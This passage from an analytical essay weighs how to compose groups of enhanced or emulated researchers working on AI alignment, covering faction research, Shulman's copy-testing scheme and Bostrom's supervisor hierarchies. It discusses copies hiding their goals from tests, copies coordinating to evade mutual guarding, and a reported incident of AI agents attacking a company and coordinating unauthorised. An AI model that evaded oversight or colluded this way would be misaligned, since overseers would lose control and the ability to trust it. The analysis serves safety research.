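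Some stakes are hard to divide. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, which only one could hold. Fearon finds indivisibility a less convincing explanation for war than the others, because rivals can usually pay compensation, take turns or draw lots. Mafia families apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem. A lottery can give each side the same chance of winning everything as a fight would, without the losses from fighting, so even two people who think half a victory is nearly worthless should prefer the lottery, provided the loser will accept the result.

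The side that loses a draw has less reason to accept the result if the decision is irreversible. Enhanced researchers who solved alignment might have to decide what aims to give a superintelligent AI, and the side that lost that draw might never get another chance to influence them.

### Two large camps or many small ones

The risk of a fight may also depend on how members' values are distributed. Research on civil war offers two measures of how a population is divided, both based on each group's share π of the population. Fractionalization, 1 − Σπ², is the chance that two people picked at random belong to different groups. *Ethnic Polarization, Potential Conflict, and Civil Wars* (Montalvo and Reynal-Querol, 2005) instead used an index of polarization, 4Σπ²(1 − π). For two equal groups, fractionalization is 1 − (0.25 + 0.25), or 0.5, and polarization is 4 × (0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5), or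 1, its highest possible value.

| How twenty people divide | Fractionalization | Polarization |
|---|---|---|
| One group of 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Two groups of 10 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Four groups of 5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Ten groups of 2 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| One group of 18, one of 2 | 0.18 | 0.36 |

Fractionalization keeps rising as the twenty people divide into a larger number of equal groups. Polarization peaks at two groups and then falls, because squaring the shares gives large groups extra weight. The polarization index is based on the idea that a rebellion needs many people. A minority of nearly half can hope to win, but if the twenty were split into ten pairs, the pairs would first have to agree on an alliance.

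Montalvo and Reynal-Querol compared both indices with civil wars in 138 countries from 1960 to 1999. After they controlled for income, population and other factors, ethnic polarization predicted civil war and ethnic fractionalization did not. Raising polarization by one standard deviation from the average increased the probability of conflict by 67%. In an earlier version of their paper, they reported that civil wars had occurred in nine of the ten most ethnically polarized countries, compared with four of the ten most fractionalized.

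Fearon and Laitin (2003), in *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War*, studied 161 countries from 1945 to 1999. They found that ethnically diverse countries had more civil wars, but the link disappeared once they controlled for income. Countries with an ethnic majority and a minority of at least 8% were also no more likely to have a civil war. Poverty, political instability, mountains and a large population did predict war, and Fearon and Laitin think these conditions help small bands of guerrillas survive against a weak government. When income per person was $1,000 lower, the odds of a war starting in a given year were 41% higher. The odds were also about five times higher in a state's first two years of independence.

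The studies measured war and division differently. Fearon and Laitin asked whether a war began in a given year, while Montalvo and Reynal-Querol asked whether a country had one at any time in a five-year period, so a long war could count several times. Fearon and Laitin's test for a divided country treated a minority of 8% like one of 45%, although in a country with only two groups the polarization index would be 0.29 in the first case and 0.99 in the second. Dimico suggests that earlier studies may have missed a link between fractionalization and conflict because they counted only conflicts with many deaths. There is some evidence that two large camps are dangerous, but it depends on choices like these.

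*Ethnicity and Conflict* (Esteban, Mayoral and Ray, 2012) offers a reason why both measures might matter. Some prizes, such as political power and religious dominance, are public, so everyone on the winning side enjoys them in full, however many winners there are. Other prizes, such as oil money, are private, and the winners must divide them. Small groups have more reason to fight for private prizes because each member would get a larger share.

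In their theory, if each group acts as a single unit, the intensity of conflict is approximately λP + (1 − λ)F, where λ is the share of the stakes that is public, F is fractionalization, and P is a measure of polarization that accounts for how far apart the groups' preferences are. The formula fitted data on 138 countries from 1960 to 2008 fairly well. Polarization mattered more where an autocratic government made political power more valuable, and fractionalization mattered more where there was oil to capture.

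To apply the formula to the group of twenty, suppose that all factions are equally far apart and each loses the whole public prize when another wins, which makes P a quarter of the polarization index in the table. Two camps of ten then have a conflict intensity of 0.25 over a purely public prize and 0.5 over a purely private one. For ten pairs, the figures are 0.09 and 0.9. The ten pairs fight less than the two camps only if public prizes make up more than about 71% of the stakes. Having many small factions would therefore reduce conflict over what the future should be like but increase it over money, equipment and credit.

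Nations are an imperfect model for a research group. Ethnic groups may have similar values, and people with different values may belong to the same ethnic group. Civil wars happen mostly in poor countries with weak governments, whereas sponsors could choose the members of a research group, pay them well and dismiss them. But the comparison can also understate the danger. The polarization index is low for ten pairs because two people can do little in a civil war, but one enhanced person might be able to do great harm alone. And if weak government matters as much as Fearon and Laitin think, a research group could become more dangerous as its members outgrow their sponsors' control, whatever their values.

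### Evidence from work teams

Work teams are closer in size to a research group. In a 1999 study of 92 workgroups by Karen Jehn, Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale, teams whose members had different information performed better, apparently because they argued more about the task. Differences in values made people less satisfied, less committed and less inclined to stay, and personal conflict seemed to be the reason. An account of this research by Stanford Graduate School of Business (1999) calls differences in goals and values potentially the most damaging kind of diversity.

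*To Agree or Not to Agree* found that people with similar values had less conflict, both personal and about the task. If arguments about the task are useful, as the 1999 study suggests, a team with similar values may lose some of that benefit while having fewer personal conflicts.

The harm in these studies was mild. An employee who dislikes her colleagues' values can look for another job, and wanting to leave is much less harmful than sabotage. An enhanced researcher might find it harder to leave, for instance if only the programme could maintain her implant.

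Teams may do worst when several differences line up. Dora Lau and Keith Murnighan named such a divide a faultline in 1998. If four of eight researchers are religious lawyers and the other four are secular physicists, religion and profession split the team into the same two camps. If two of the lawyers and two of the physicists were religious instead, each member would have something in common with people on the other side of either divide. In 2011 Sherry Thatcher and Pankaj Patel pooled 39 studies and found that stronger faultlines went with more conflict, less cohesion and worse performance. They studied demographic faultlines, such as those based on sex and race, so the result is only indirect evidence about values.

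*Diverse Backgrounds and Personalities Can Strengthen Groups*, from Stanford Graduate School of Business, describes a related finding by Neale and her colleagues. Teams of three performed better when each member came from a different ethnic or racial group than when two came from one group and the third from another. The polarization index is 0.89 in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference. Perhaps the harm comes from one member being alone against a pair.

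Faultlines also affect how sponsors should assign treatments. Sponsors might use two treatments so that the whole group doesn't share the same side effect. If each value camp gets a different treatment, the camps have another difference that could divide them. Sponsors can prevent this by using both treatments within each camp.

### Madison's case for many factions

James Madison defended having many factions in *The Federalist* No. 10, a 1787 essay supporting the proposed United States Constitution. He defined a faction as a group of citizens, whether a majority or a minority, who share a passion or interest opposed to other people's rights or the community's lasting interests. He thought a government could remove the causes of faction only by destroying liberty or by giving everyone the same opinions, passions and interests. He believed that destroying liberty would be worse than faction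 itself and that making everyone alike was impossible, so he looked for ways to limit the harm factions do.

Madison thought that voters could defeat a minority faction, although it might still disrupt the government and society. He considered a majority faction more dangerous because voting gives it power. He therefore favored a large republic with many parties and interests, where a majority is less likely to share a motive for oppressing the rest. If a majority does share one, its members will find it harder to discover their strength and act together.

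The point about motives also applies to a research group. If ten pairs of people each want a different future, they cannot easily form a majority that wants the same one. A majority needs at least six pairs, and there are 210 ways to choose six, so the pairs that lose one vote may well win the next. If the same twenty people were split into camps of eleven and nine, the nine could lose every time. Fearon and Laitin describe a similar argument by the political scientist Donald Horowitz about very diverse countries, where small ethnic groups need coalition partners and can often change them.

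But Madison's point about the difficulty of acting together does not apply to twenty clever colleagues, who can quickly organise a majority. Small factions may also merge. If one question comes to dominate, such as whether to publish a dangerous discovery, ten pairs can form two camps of ten, which raises the polarization index from 0.36 to 1.

Sponsors can do more about the causes of faction than Madison's government could, because they can choose people who already agree. But sponsors can choose people only by the values they hold before enhancement, and enhancement may change each person's values differently.

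### Whether enhancement would drive people apart

In *Cognitive Diversity and Moral Enhancement*, Gyngell and Easteal think that enhancement could widen the differences between people. If people are free to choose, some will improve one ability, some another, and some none. A single treatment can also have unequal effects. People metabolise caffeine differently, so a strong dose may greatly sharpen the reactions of some people who are already fast and do little for some who are slow. People who think differently may then develop different values and find cooperation harder, because it is difficult to empathise with people very unlike oneself.

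Gyngell and Easteal conclude that researchers should develop moral enhancement alongside cognitive enhancement, for example through treatments that increase empathy. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu had already called for moral enhancement to stop a few malicious people from using new powers for mass destruction. John Harris objected that this would work only if everyone were treated. His objection does not apply to Gyngell and Easteal's argument, because cooperation could improve even if some people refused treatment.

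Gyngell and Easteal's argument has other weaknesses, some of which they acknowledge. They call it an open question whether enhancement would increase variety at all. Drugs that mimic dopamine, for example, improve working memory most in people whose working memory is poor, which narrows the differences between people. A programme that gives everyone the same treatment also gives people less room to choose differently than the free market they have in mind. And they offer little evidence that people who think differently will come to want different things, saying only that it may happen.

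Empathy would also solve only part of the problem. In Fearon's model of shifting power, the two sides understand each other's motives perfectly and still fight, because neither can rely on the other to keep a deal. A treatment that made people keep their promises would help more. Gyngell and Easteal's example of an empathy treatment is oxytocin, a hormone that people can take as a nasal spray. But in 2011 Carsten De Dreu and colleagues reported that it made Dutch men favour their own group over outsiders, which could deepen the divisions in a team. Any moral enhancement that the whole group took would also be a shared cause.

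### People with the same values also fight

A uniform group would not necessarily be peaceful. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both wanted mathematics to advance, but they argued long and bitterly over who had invented calculus. Joseph Stalin and Leon Trotsky were both committed communists, but they disagreed about strategy and competed for power, and Stalin eventually had Trotsky murdered. Among the poorest countries in Fearon and Laitin's data, the more ethnically homogeneous ones tended to have more civil wars. This is weak evidence about values, since people of one ethnicity can disagree about almost everything, but it suggests that removing a visible difference may leave many other causes of conflict.

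People with "the same values" can still have opposed aims. For example, two people who both want to be in charge cannot both get their way. Two complete altruists who both want the greatest total welfare do want the same outcome, but they might still compete to lead if each thought her own judgement was better, and enhancement could give each of them good reasons to think so. But their dispute would be about facts, so evidence could in principle settle it, and neither would gain by winning if the other turned out to be right.

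The formula from Esteban and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how much agreement about values would help. Twenty people who agree about the future but each want the credit and the top job are twenty factions of one. Their fractionalization is 0.95 and the whole prize is private, so the intensity of conflict is also 0.95. That is nearly four times the 0.25 for two camps disputing a purely public prize. But intensity here measures the effort put into the conflict relative to what is at stake. The two camps would fight harder in absolute terms if they cared more than about four times as much about the shape of the future as the twenty rivals care about leadership.

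Differing values seem likely to produce rival factions among people who care enough about the future to join a cognitive enhancement programme. Choosing people with the same values therefore removes what is probably the most dangerous dispute. Sponsors of a uniform group would still need rules about who leads, who gets the credit and how the others can replace a leader.

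## Copying one trusted emulated researcher

The most uniform group possible would be many copies of one person. If sponsors could emulate a researcher they trusted, they could run a thousand copies of her at once, all starting with the same values, memories and habits of thought. All the copies made from one emulated person form a lineage, which should have fewer disputes about the future than any team of different people. However, every copy would also have the original's flaws. Nobody has emulated a human being, and the main proposals for using copies this way are more than ten years old.

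### Shulman's scheme

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, described how someone could produce any number of workers with the same trusted motives. The scheme has four steps:

1. Save a snapshot, a stored state of the emulation from which a computer can start identical copies.
2. Start some copies and test them, with psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of the running software.
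3. If the results are good, start as many copies from the same snapshot as the work requires.
4. After a short period of work, delete each copy and replace it with a fresh one.

The sponsors can test copies of the researcher in staged situations. A copy might find an apparently unsecured connection to the outside network, or a colleague might invite it to join a plot. The sponsors watch what it does, delete it and try a different test on the next copy. No copy remembers the earlier tests, so none can learn from them what the sponsors are looking for. An ordinary employer cannot do this, because a person who has sat through one interview is better prepared for the next.

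The last step is meant to stop the copies' aims from drifting. Copies with different experiences might come to want different things, but a copy that works for only a week has little time to change. Shulman thinks the copies could consent to deletion because they share aims that their replacements will carry on. He uses the term "superorganism" for a group of related emulations that are ready to sacrifice themselves in this way.

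Snapshots would also make the copies more productive. People work worse when they are tired or bored, so sponsors could save the researcher at her best and start every short task from that state. Shulman suggests this might multiply her output severalfold on tasks of less than about an hour. For longer tasks, one copy could learn the material first, and new copies started from a snapshot of her could then do the separate parts. Sponsors could also teach thousands of copies in different ways and use the best performer as the template for the next generation. But each new template would be a slightly different person, so the sponsors would have to test her again.

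### Treaties and permanent rule

Shulman thinks superorganisms could make the world much safer or much worse. They could make it safer by enforcing agreements that states cannot enforce now. For example, two governments might want to ban a dangerous technology but refuse to admit each other's inspectors for fear of spies. If each government consists of copies from its own lineage, the two can form joint inspection teams. Each team runs inside a program that protects its members from tampering and whose code both sides can read. Each member can raise an alarm independently, and all messages are short and public, so that nobody can hide a coded message in them. The treaty's sponsors regularly return the inspectors to a saved state, which makes them forget any military secrets they saw.

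Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, describes how a leader might use the same ability to erase memories to cheat on a treaty. She could order her subordinates to break the treaty and hide it even from her, then have her memory of the order erased and pass any lie detector. He thinks inspections should ideally begin before anyone has had a chance to make such arrangements.

A government could use copies of one loyal snapshot to staff its whole army, police force and civil service. Shulman imagines one copy for every other resident. Such a force could uphold a liberal constitution or impose a permanent totalitarian regime. Present dictatorships are vulnerable because their officials have doubts, grow old and are replaced by people with their own opinions. A regime that restarted its officials from a file would not have this weakness. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues that digital error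 correction could preserve a set of values almost perfectly for millions or even billions of years. If the regime kept copies in many places, only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate decision could wipe them out.

A lineage might also be harder to deter from war. In Shulman's example, either of two powers could destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. Most people would find that prospect terrible, but a lineage that deletes and restarts its members every day might see those deaths as a temporary shortage of computers.

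### Hanson's reply

The economist Robin Hanson replies in *Shulman On Superorgs* that most of these gains do not require shared values. People already coordinate through property rights, contracts and trade. An emulation could agree to the terms of a copy's life before the copy exists, for example that it will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay for its computing. Even people with identical values can coordinate badly. Hanson observes that brains and small teams share values much more fully than nations do, and infers that it is hard to keep values the same on a large scale. He argues that Shulman has shown at most that organisations of emulations may be somewhat larger than today's, not that one would absorb a whole civilisation.

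Hanson also thinks a lineage that keeps returning to a single snapshot would innovate less. Copies that work on different tasks learn different things, and there may be no way to merge their minds afterwards. The copy that is best on average may be much worse at each task than a specialist. He also suspects that making people extremely loyal would weaken something else, perhaps mental agility, because evolution has already adapted them to loyal teams.

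Bostrom's partial answer is to train copies in different fields, so that one learns accounting and another electrical engineering. This gives the lineage different skills, though not different talents. The sponsors also have a separate snapshot to test for each branch, and the branches become less alike the longer they run.

Hanson seems right that contracts could solve many problems in an economy of emulations, but they help less when a copy's values change. A copy that agreed on Monday to stop on Friday may have changed its mind by Friday, and the sponsors can then enforce the contract only as far as they control the hardware. His point about lost learning is harder to answer, especially for research.

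### A thousand tests of one person

Testing a thousand copies is far more thorough than any interview, but it tests only one person. Suppose the researcher has a flaw that shows in one situation out of 500. Someone who watched her in ten situations would have a 2% chance of seeing it, while testing a thousand copies in a thousand different situations would have an 86% chance of revealing it. If all the copies faced the same situation, most would probably repeat the same behaviour.

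Some flaws might not show in any test. The researcher agreed to the scheme before the sponsors saved her emulation for copying, so every copy knows from the start that an apparent opportunity to misbehave may be staged. If she has hidden aims, each copy has a reason to behave well until it is sure that the opportunity is real. Bostrom warns that emulations as clever as humans could hide their goals while being watched. The uncertainty also helps the sponsors, since a copy that cannot tell a test from reality has the same reason to behave well in both. But a copy with real power over an advanced AI system might be able to tell the difference.

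Any flaw that the tests miss will be in every copy. If the snapshot has a 5% chance of containing something that will make her diverge, there is a 5% chance that most of her thousand copies will diverge. Even if the correlation between copies were 0.95 instead of 1, the effective number of independent people among them would be only 1.05.

A persuasive argument could spread to almost every copy. If one copy finds what looks like a good reason to disobey the sponsors, the others will probably find it convincing too, because they think the same way. Replacing the copies each week erases the conclusion, but the new copies start with the same mind and may reach it again. Sponsors who learn of the argument can, however, show it to a fresh copy in a closed setting and see how she reacts before any other copy reads it.

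### Drift among the copies

Copies might also diverge separately. If each of 1,000 copies has an independent 0.1% chance of diverging before its replacement, the chance that at least one diverges is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. To bring that down to 5%, the sponsors would have to reduce each copy's risk to about one in 20,000.

The sponsors would also find it hard to know whether they had succeeded. If the true risk of failure is 0.1% per run, a thousand trial runs will still pass without a failure 37% of the time. To be 95% confident that the risk is no higher than one in 20,000, the sponsors need about 60,000 runs without a failure, and those runs must resemble the real work in length and content. A lineage could perhaps complete that many runs, though no group of ordinary people could.

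A lineage can have both a shared flaw and separate drift. If the chance of the flaw is 5% and the chance that at least one copy drifts is 63%, the chance that at least one copy diverges is 65%. A majority vote protects very well against drift, because hundreds of copies will practically never drift independently at the same time, but it doesn't protect against the shared flaw. A thousand copies deciding by majority are therefore about as risky as the one researcher they came from. They are far riskier than she is if a single copy can do the damage and the others don't intervene. The other 999 are as able as the copy that changed and know how it thinks, but they would have to stop about 95% of drifting copies to reduce the 63% risk to 5%.

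How much replacement helps depends on how values change. Suppose each copy has a 0.1% risk of diverging over a week, and the sponsors replace the copies every day instead of every week. If values change suddenly, and are equally likely to do so at any moment, about one copy a week will still diverge, but it will have half a day on average before being replaced, instead of three and a half days. That would interrupt a slow scheme, such as gathering followers, but half a day may be enough time to release something dangerous.

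Daily replacement works much better against gradual change. If drift consists of many small random steps, its typical size grows with the square root of time, so a day's drift is about 38% as large as a week's. So if only one copy in a thousand drifts a certain distance within a week, practically none would drift that far within a day.

### Work that needs a memory

Replacing a copy also destroys what it has learned. That hardly matters for a task that takes an hour, but developing a theory of alignment might take years. If each copy needs three weeks to master a problem and the sponsors replace it after four, it spends three quarters of its time catching up.

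Shulman's new snapshots would save the researcher's progress, but they would also save any drift. Over ten years of weekly snapshots, changes that began in single copies could build up in the template, and every copy made from it would inherit them. In the model of small random steps, drift over ten years is about 23 times as large as drift over one week.

As a compromise, each copy could write down what it found, and its successor could start from the original snapshot and read the notes. This should work well for mathematical proofs, because the successor can check every step. It would work less well for an experienced researcher's sense of which approaches are worth trying, which is hard to put in writing. The notes can also contain the argument that changed the previous copy's mind, and reading it might change the successor's mind too.

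The sponsors would still have the original snapshot, so they could start it again and ask the researcher as she was ten years ago what she thinks of the person she has become.

### Bostrom's review panels

Bostrom proposes something similar for emulations that start with good motives but might lose them through enhancement. The sponsors would give each new enhancement to a few emulations first. A panel of emulations without the enhancement would study the effects, and the others would receive it only if the panel was satisfied. Any emulations that had changed for the worse would get no further enhancements and would lose their part in important decisions. These emulations would be a small minority, so they should find it hard to take over.

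Bostrom points out that this is only as safe as the panel's tests. The panel can check its tests only on minds of existing ability, but must use them to judge more capable minds. Small steps and long trials reduce the problem, though a project racing against rivals may not have time for them. A subtle flaw might also grow over many steps and become visible only when the emulations are superintelligent. If each of ten steps has a 1% chance of introducing a flaw that the panel misses, the chance over all ten is nearly 10%. He therefore suggests that some unmodified members keep reviewing the enhanced ones and have the power to undo earlier changes.

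A panel of copies made before a researcher was enhanced would probably be the best judge of whether she has changed. But the copies would be poor judges of faults she has always had, and they might be too ready to believe someone who thinks and talks just as they do.

Bostrom also considers how less able minds could keep control of more able ones. He imagines one police agent for every two workers, one special police agent for every two police agents, and so on. If every agent costs the same to run, the police can never cost more than the workers, because ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … never exceeds 1. Supervisors could watch everything their subordinates did, invite them to join simulated conspiracies, and pause them, delete them or return them to an earlier state. A few humans would control the whole structure.

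Bostrom admits that few historical societies give grounds for confidence that such a hierarchy would last. Unlike historical rulers, however, those in charge could return a rebellious copy to its state before it rebelled, so the hierarchy should be good at containing a single copy that drifts. But if every copy comes from one snapshot, a shared flaw affects the supervisors as well as the workers. If the hierarchy works as intended, the few humans at the top have the kind of control that Shulman feared could become permanent.

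Researchers could also change an emulation's motives directly, with the software equivalent of psychoactive drugs. Bostrom expects experiments to be easier on emulations than on living brains, but ethical objections to experimenting on human minds could slow the research. Emulations might then become superintelligent before anyone had properly tested their goals.

### How near emulation is, and faults that every emulation might share

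To emulate a person, engineers would need a very detailed scan of her brain, a good model of how its cells work and a computer powerful enough to run the emulation. According to Shulman, a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom suggested that this might be feasible by mid-century. As of 2026, nobody is close to doing it. Biologists mapped the wiring of a worm with 302 neurons in 1986. In 2024 they published the complete wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, and in 2025 they mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, roughly a five-hundredth of the whole. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 600,000 times as many as the fly's.

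Even a complete wiring diagram of a brain would not be enough to emulate it. In 2024 Benson-Tilsen wrote that scientists partly understand what happens in a neuron in less than a second, but know little about processes that take more than about five seconds, which thinking also requires. Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, named computational neuroscience as the most likely bottleneck. She also raised the possibility that a partly controlled AI could develop emulation. People who expect AI to greatly speed up science should therefore expect emulation sooner. But an AI that could do this work might already be dangerous enough to pose the problem the emulated researchers were supposed to solve.

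The first emulations might also be bad copies. Benson-Tilsen considers the structures that shape values hard to model. They lie beneath the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and vary more in their physiology than the cortex does. He expects engineers to copy what they can and fill in the rest with whatever seems to work. The resulting emulation could speak and reason like the original researcher but have, for example, a weaker sense of guilt. The researcher's friends might notice an obvious change in personality but miss one that shows only under temptation.

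This kind of fault could affect everyone the engineers emulate. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, asks whether the first working emulation will reproduce low-level detail with little understanding of how the mind works or rely heavily on theories about it. Either way, every emulation made with that software would have the same missing detail or mistaken theory, so using several lineages would not remove the fault.

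Shulman (2012), in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, thought early emulations might resemble brain-damaged amnesiacs whom engineers had gradually altered to perform better. A company or state that waited for better emulations might lose an enormous advantage to a competitor that did not. He argued that untrustworthy emulations could help develop trustworthy ones under human supervision. Supervision would slow the work, but he still expected it to go much faster than it would without the emulations.

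Salamon, too, saw speed as a reason to want emulations. If a project four years ahead of its rivals could run researchers at a thousand times human speed, they would have 4,000 years of working time to design safety measures. That estimate assumes their work rarely has to wait for slow experiments. Their values could also drift over those 4,000 years, unless the sponsors kept replacing the researchers.

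### Evidence from copies of AI models

A large language model is the nearest existing thing to a lineage. A company can start thousands of instances from one stored file and discard each instance's working memory when its task ends. This is much like Shulman's scheme, except that the model is not a copy of any person.

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such copies could coordinate without communicating. The researchers gave 16 language models and 301 people in the United States twelve open-ended requests, such as naming a city or a colour. In one version, any valid answer was accepted. In another, participants succeeded only if they gave the same answer as an unseen partner, and in a third only if they gave a different one. Each person took part in one version, while each model answered every request fifty times in all three. The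 table shows how often two answers matched.

| Pair | Any answer will do | Matching pays | Differing pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |

Copies of a model were much better than people at choosing the same answer and much worse at choosing different ones. Models often wrote in their reasoning that they should pick something obscure, yet two copies still gave the same answer more than a quarter of the time. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made little difference on average, but having it list many valid answers and choose one at random helped. Models that reason step by step were also better at differing. DeepSeek-R1 matched its own copy only 11% of the time when the goal was to differ, compared with 93% for Gemma 3, so more capable copies may have less of this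 problem.

If sponsors want a thousand copies of a researcher to try a thousand approaches, they can easily prevent duplication by numbering the copies and assigning each one an approach. The copies would still share the same blind spots, however. Their ability to make matching choices without communicating is also a danger when they guard one another. Sponsors might keep two copies apart to prevent a plot, but each may be able to guess when the other would act.

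The requests were trivial and the models had nothing at stake, so the experiment is weak evidence about serious decisions. It also compares copies of a model with different people, since nobody can pair a person with her own copy, so part of the gap might come from differences between models and people. But the middle row suggests that copying accounts for much of the gap. When differing was rewarded, replacing the second copy with another model reduced matches from 27% to 9%, most of the way to the human figure.

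In a far more serious, real incident in July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI attacked the AI company Hugging Face over several days and coordinated on a message board that nobody had authorised. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the AI evaluation group METR. Redwood Research estimates that a second model accounted for only about 5% of the activity, so most of it presumably came from copies of one model.

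If so, copies of one model can work together on something their operator has not authorised. But these agents were in contact with one another, so the incident does not show whether each would have done the same alone. Also, nobody had chosen them for their character, as sponsors would choose a researcher.

### The moral cost of deleting copies

If emulations are conscious, deleting one may amount to killing someone. Sponsors who replaced a thousand copies every week would delete 52,000 a year.

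Shulman points out that some people would disagree. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, such as overlapping memories and intentions. On this view, an emulation that is deleted and replaced by a copy saved the night before might lose no more than someone who forgets a night of drinking. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person would survive if a machine destroyed her body and built an exact copy elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought she would die. But the copy in that question continues from the person's last moment, while a deleted emulation's replacement has no memory of the emulation's final week.

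Bostrom admits that his hierarchy of supervisors sounds like a North Korean labour camp. He suggests using only volunteers, giving them comfortable surroundings and time to rest, and letting them withdraw whenever they like. Instead of deleting copies, the sponsors could store them and promise to restart them in better conditions once the danger has passed. Storage seems clearly better than deletion, and it would also let the sponsors question a copy later about what it did.

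The right to withdraw is harder to reconcile with control over the copies. A copy that asks to keep running after its week ends may have acquired new aims, or it may simply want to live. The sponsors might be unable to tell which, and under their scheme they have a reason to treat both as faults.

The need for consent also limits whom they can choose, because the researcher must be content for thousands of her copies to end. She might hold an unusual view of personal identity, or be so devoted to a cause that she would die for it again and again. It isn't clear that someone so devoted could safely be trusted with so much power.

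## Ways to compose a group

Sponsors can choose from five designs that fall between a thousand copies of one person and a group with nothing in common. Each guards against a different danger. Nobody has tried any of them on enhanced people.

### A shared minimum, with variety in everything else

Sponsors could require every member to be honest, to care about other people and to refuse to seize power, and otherwise choose as varied a group as possible. Yudkowsky and Soares say the researchers should start out visibly altruistic, which is part of this requirement. Such a group could include a Catholic lawyer and an atheist physicist who disagree about almost everything else.

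A good minimum lowers every member's risk of diverging, which helps under any decision rule. If it halves that risk from 10% to 5%, the chance that at least one of five independent people diverges falls from 41% to 23%, and the chance that a majority does falls from 0.9% to 0.1%. Honesty would also make factions less dangerous. In Fearon's account, rivals fight because neither can rely on the other to keep a deal. Two camps of people who keep their promises, and know this about each other, would have much less reason to fight.

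The requirements are harder to write than they look. "Caring about other people" doesn't specify how much weight to give foreigners or people not yet born. It can also conflict with the requirement to refuse power, because someone who cares deeply about others may conclude that she has to take power to prevent a catastrophe. She must therefore refuse even when she is convinced that she would rule well. Sponsors who want this have to accept that she may also refuse on the rare occasion when taking power would have been right.

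Whoever sets the minimum gains a good deal of power too. A government might define refusing to seize power as including never opposing it. If the programme works on embryos, parents may have a stronger claim to decide. *The principle of genomic liberty* proposes that parents should be free to choose their children's genomes without state regulation, with some possible exceptions. If the law followed this principle, sponsors might be able to recommend a minimum to parents but not impose one.

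Benson-Tilsen also worries about who would volunteer. People who enhance themselves despite the warnings might tend to be reckless, selfish or overconfident, and parents who enhance their children might want to enlist them in a cause. If so, volunteers would be less likely than other people to meet the minimum.

A test could remove many unsuitable applicants if they cannot fake it. Suppose 10% of applicants fall short of the minimum, and a test rejects 80% of them along with 10% of the good applicants. Only 2.4% of those who pass then fall short. But if people who want power learn what the testers are looking for, the test might reject only 30% of the applicants who fall short. In that case, 8% of those who pass would fall short, only slightly less than the original 10%, and the sponsors would still have turned away a tenth of the good applicants.

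Faking would probably become easier after enhancement. Benson-Tilsen lists this among the dangers, since society has no experience of such people and would be worse at noticing when they deceive others or make mistakes. A person's behaviour before anyone had announced a programme is harder to fake, but it shows only what she was like before the treatment.

The law could impose some of the minimum from outside. Mehlman (2005) recalls in *Genetic Enhancement* that he earlier suggested making enhanced people fiduciaries for the unenhanced in some competitive situations. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, has a legal duty to act in someone else's interest. That duty applies whatever her character, but a court can enforce it only if the judges can tell when she has broken it.

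### Different treatments and separate institutions

Sponsors could also vary what happens to members after they join, by using several enhancement treatments and housing the members in separate institutes. N-version programming takes a similar approach, in which isolated teams write the same program.

Suppose the sponsors divide six people equally among one, two or three treatments, and each treatment has an independent 10% chance of a flaw that changes everyone given that treatment.

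| Treatments | More than half the group changes | Exactly half changes | At least one person changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 18% | 19% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 0% | 27% |

Using two treatments gives the lowest risk of a changed majority, but a single flaw splits the group three against three, and the changed half can block every decision. With three treatments, a single flaw affects only two people, and the other four can still outvote them, but the chance that somebody changes is higher than with two.

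The second and third treatments will probably be worse than the first, since sponsors would otherwise have preferred them. But if the best treatment has a 10% risk, using all three still makes a changed majority less likely than using the best one alone, as long as the other two each have a risk below 25%.

That condition may be hard to meet. It probably rules out emulation, which Benson-Tilsen considers the method most likely to alter values. Another method in his survey would use signalling molecules to switch on useful brain states in adults, such as a child's capacity to learn, but he wrote that nobody knows what harm this might do. A third would transplant more than a hundred million lab-grown neurons into a person's brain, which he called complex and risky surgery. He also thought it worth trying to link two people's brains with thousands of electrodes, but this would work against the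 purpose of this design, because whatever changed one person might reach the other through the link.

Another drawback of separate institutes is that people cannot build on results they have not seen. Benson-Tilsen thinks alignment research is especially hard to divide. Progress often consists of finding out why a whole class of solutions cannot work, and researchers who do not know this will probably keep working on one of those solutions.

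Suppose a solution needs ten discoveries in sequence, and each institute takes a year on average to make the next one, though the time varies by chance. Five institutes that share each discovery immediately need about two years for all ten, because one of them makes the next discovery in about a fifth of a year on average. If they share nothing, the fastest of the five needs between six and seven years.

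As a compromise, institutes could exchange finished results on fixed dates, after each has written down its own conclusions. This recovers some of the lost time, but it also lets persuasive but bad arguments spread. Secrecy between institutes run by different countries could itself be dangerous. Benson-Tilsen suggests that a government that sees another country enhancing people without sharing the method might hurry to build advanced AI to avoid falling behind.

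### Several lineages in place of one

Sponsors who want a thousand emulated workers could run 200 copies of each of five people instead of a thousand copies of one. If all the copies of a person diverge together, each set of 200 counts as one member of the earlier five-person group, in which 2 percentage points of each member's 10% risk came from a shared cause. For emulated workers, that cause could be a fault in the emulation software.

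| Lineages | Most lineages diverge | At least one diverges |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 3.9% | 24% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 36% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 54% |

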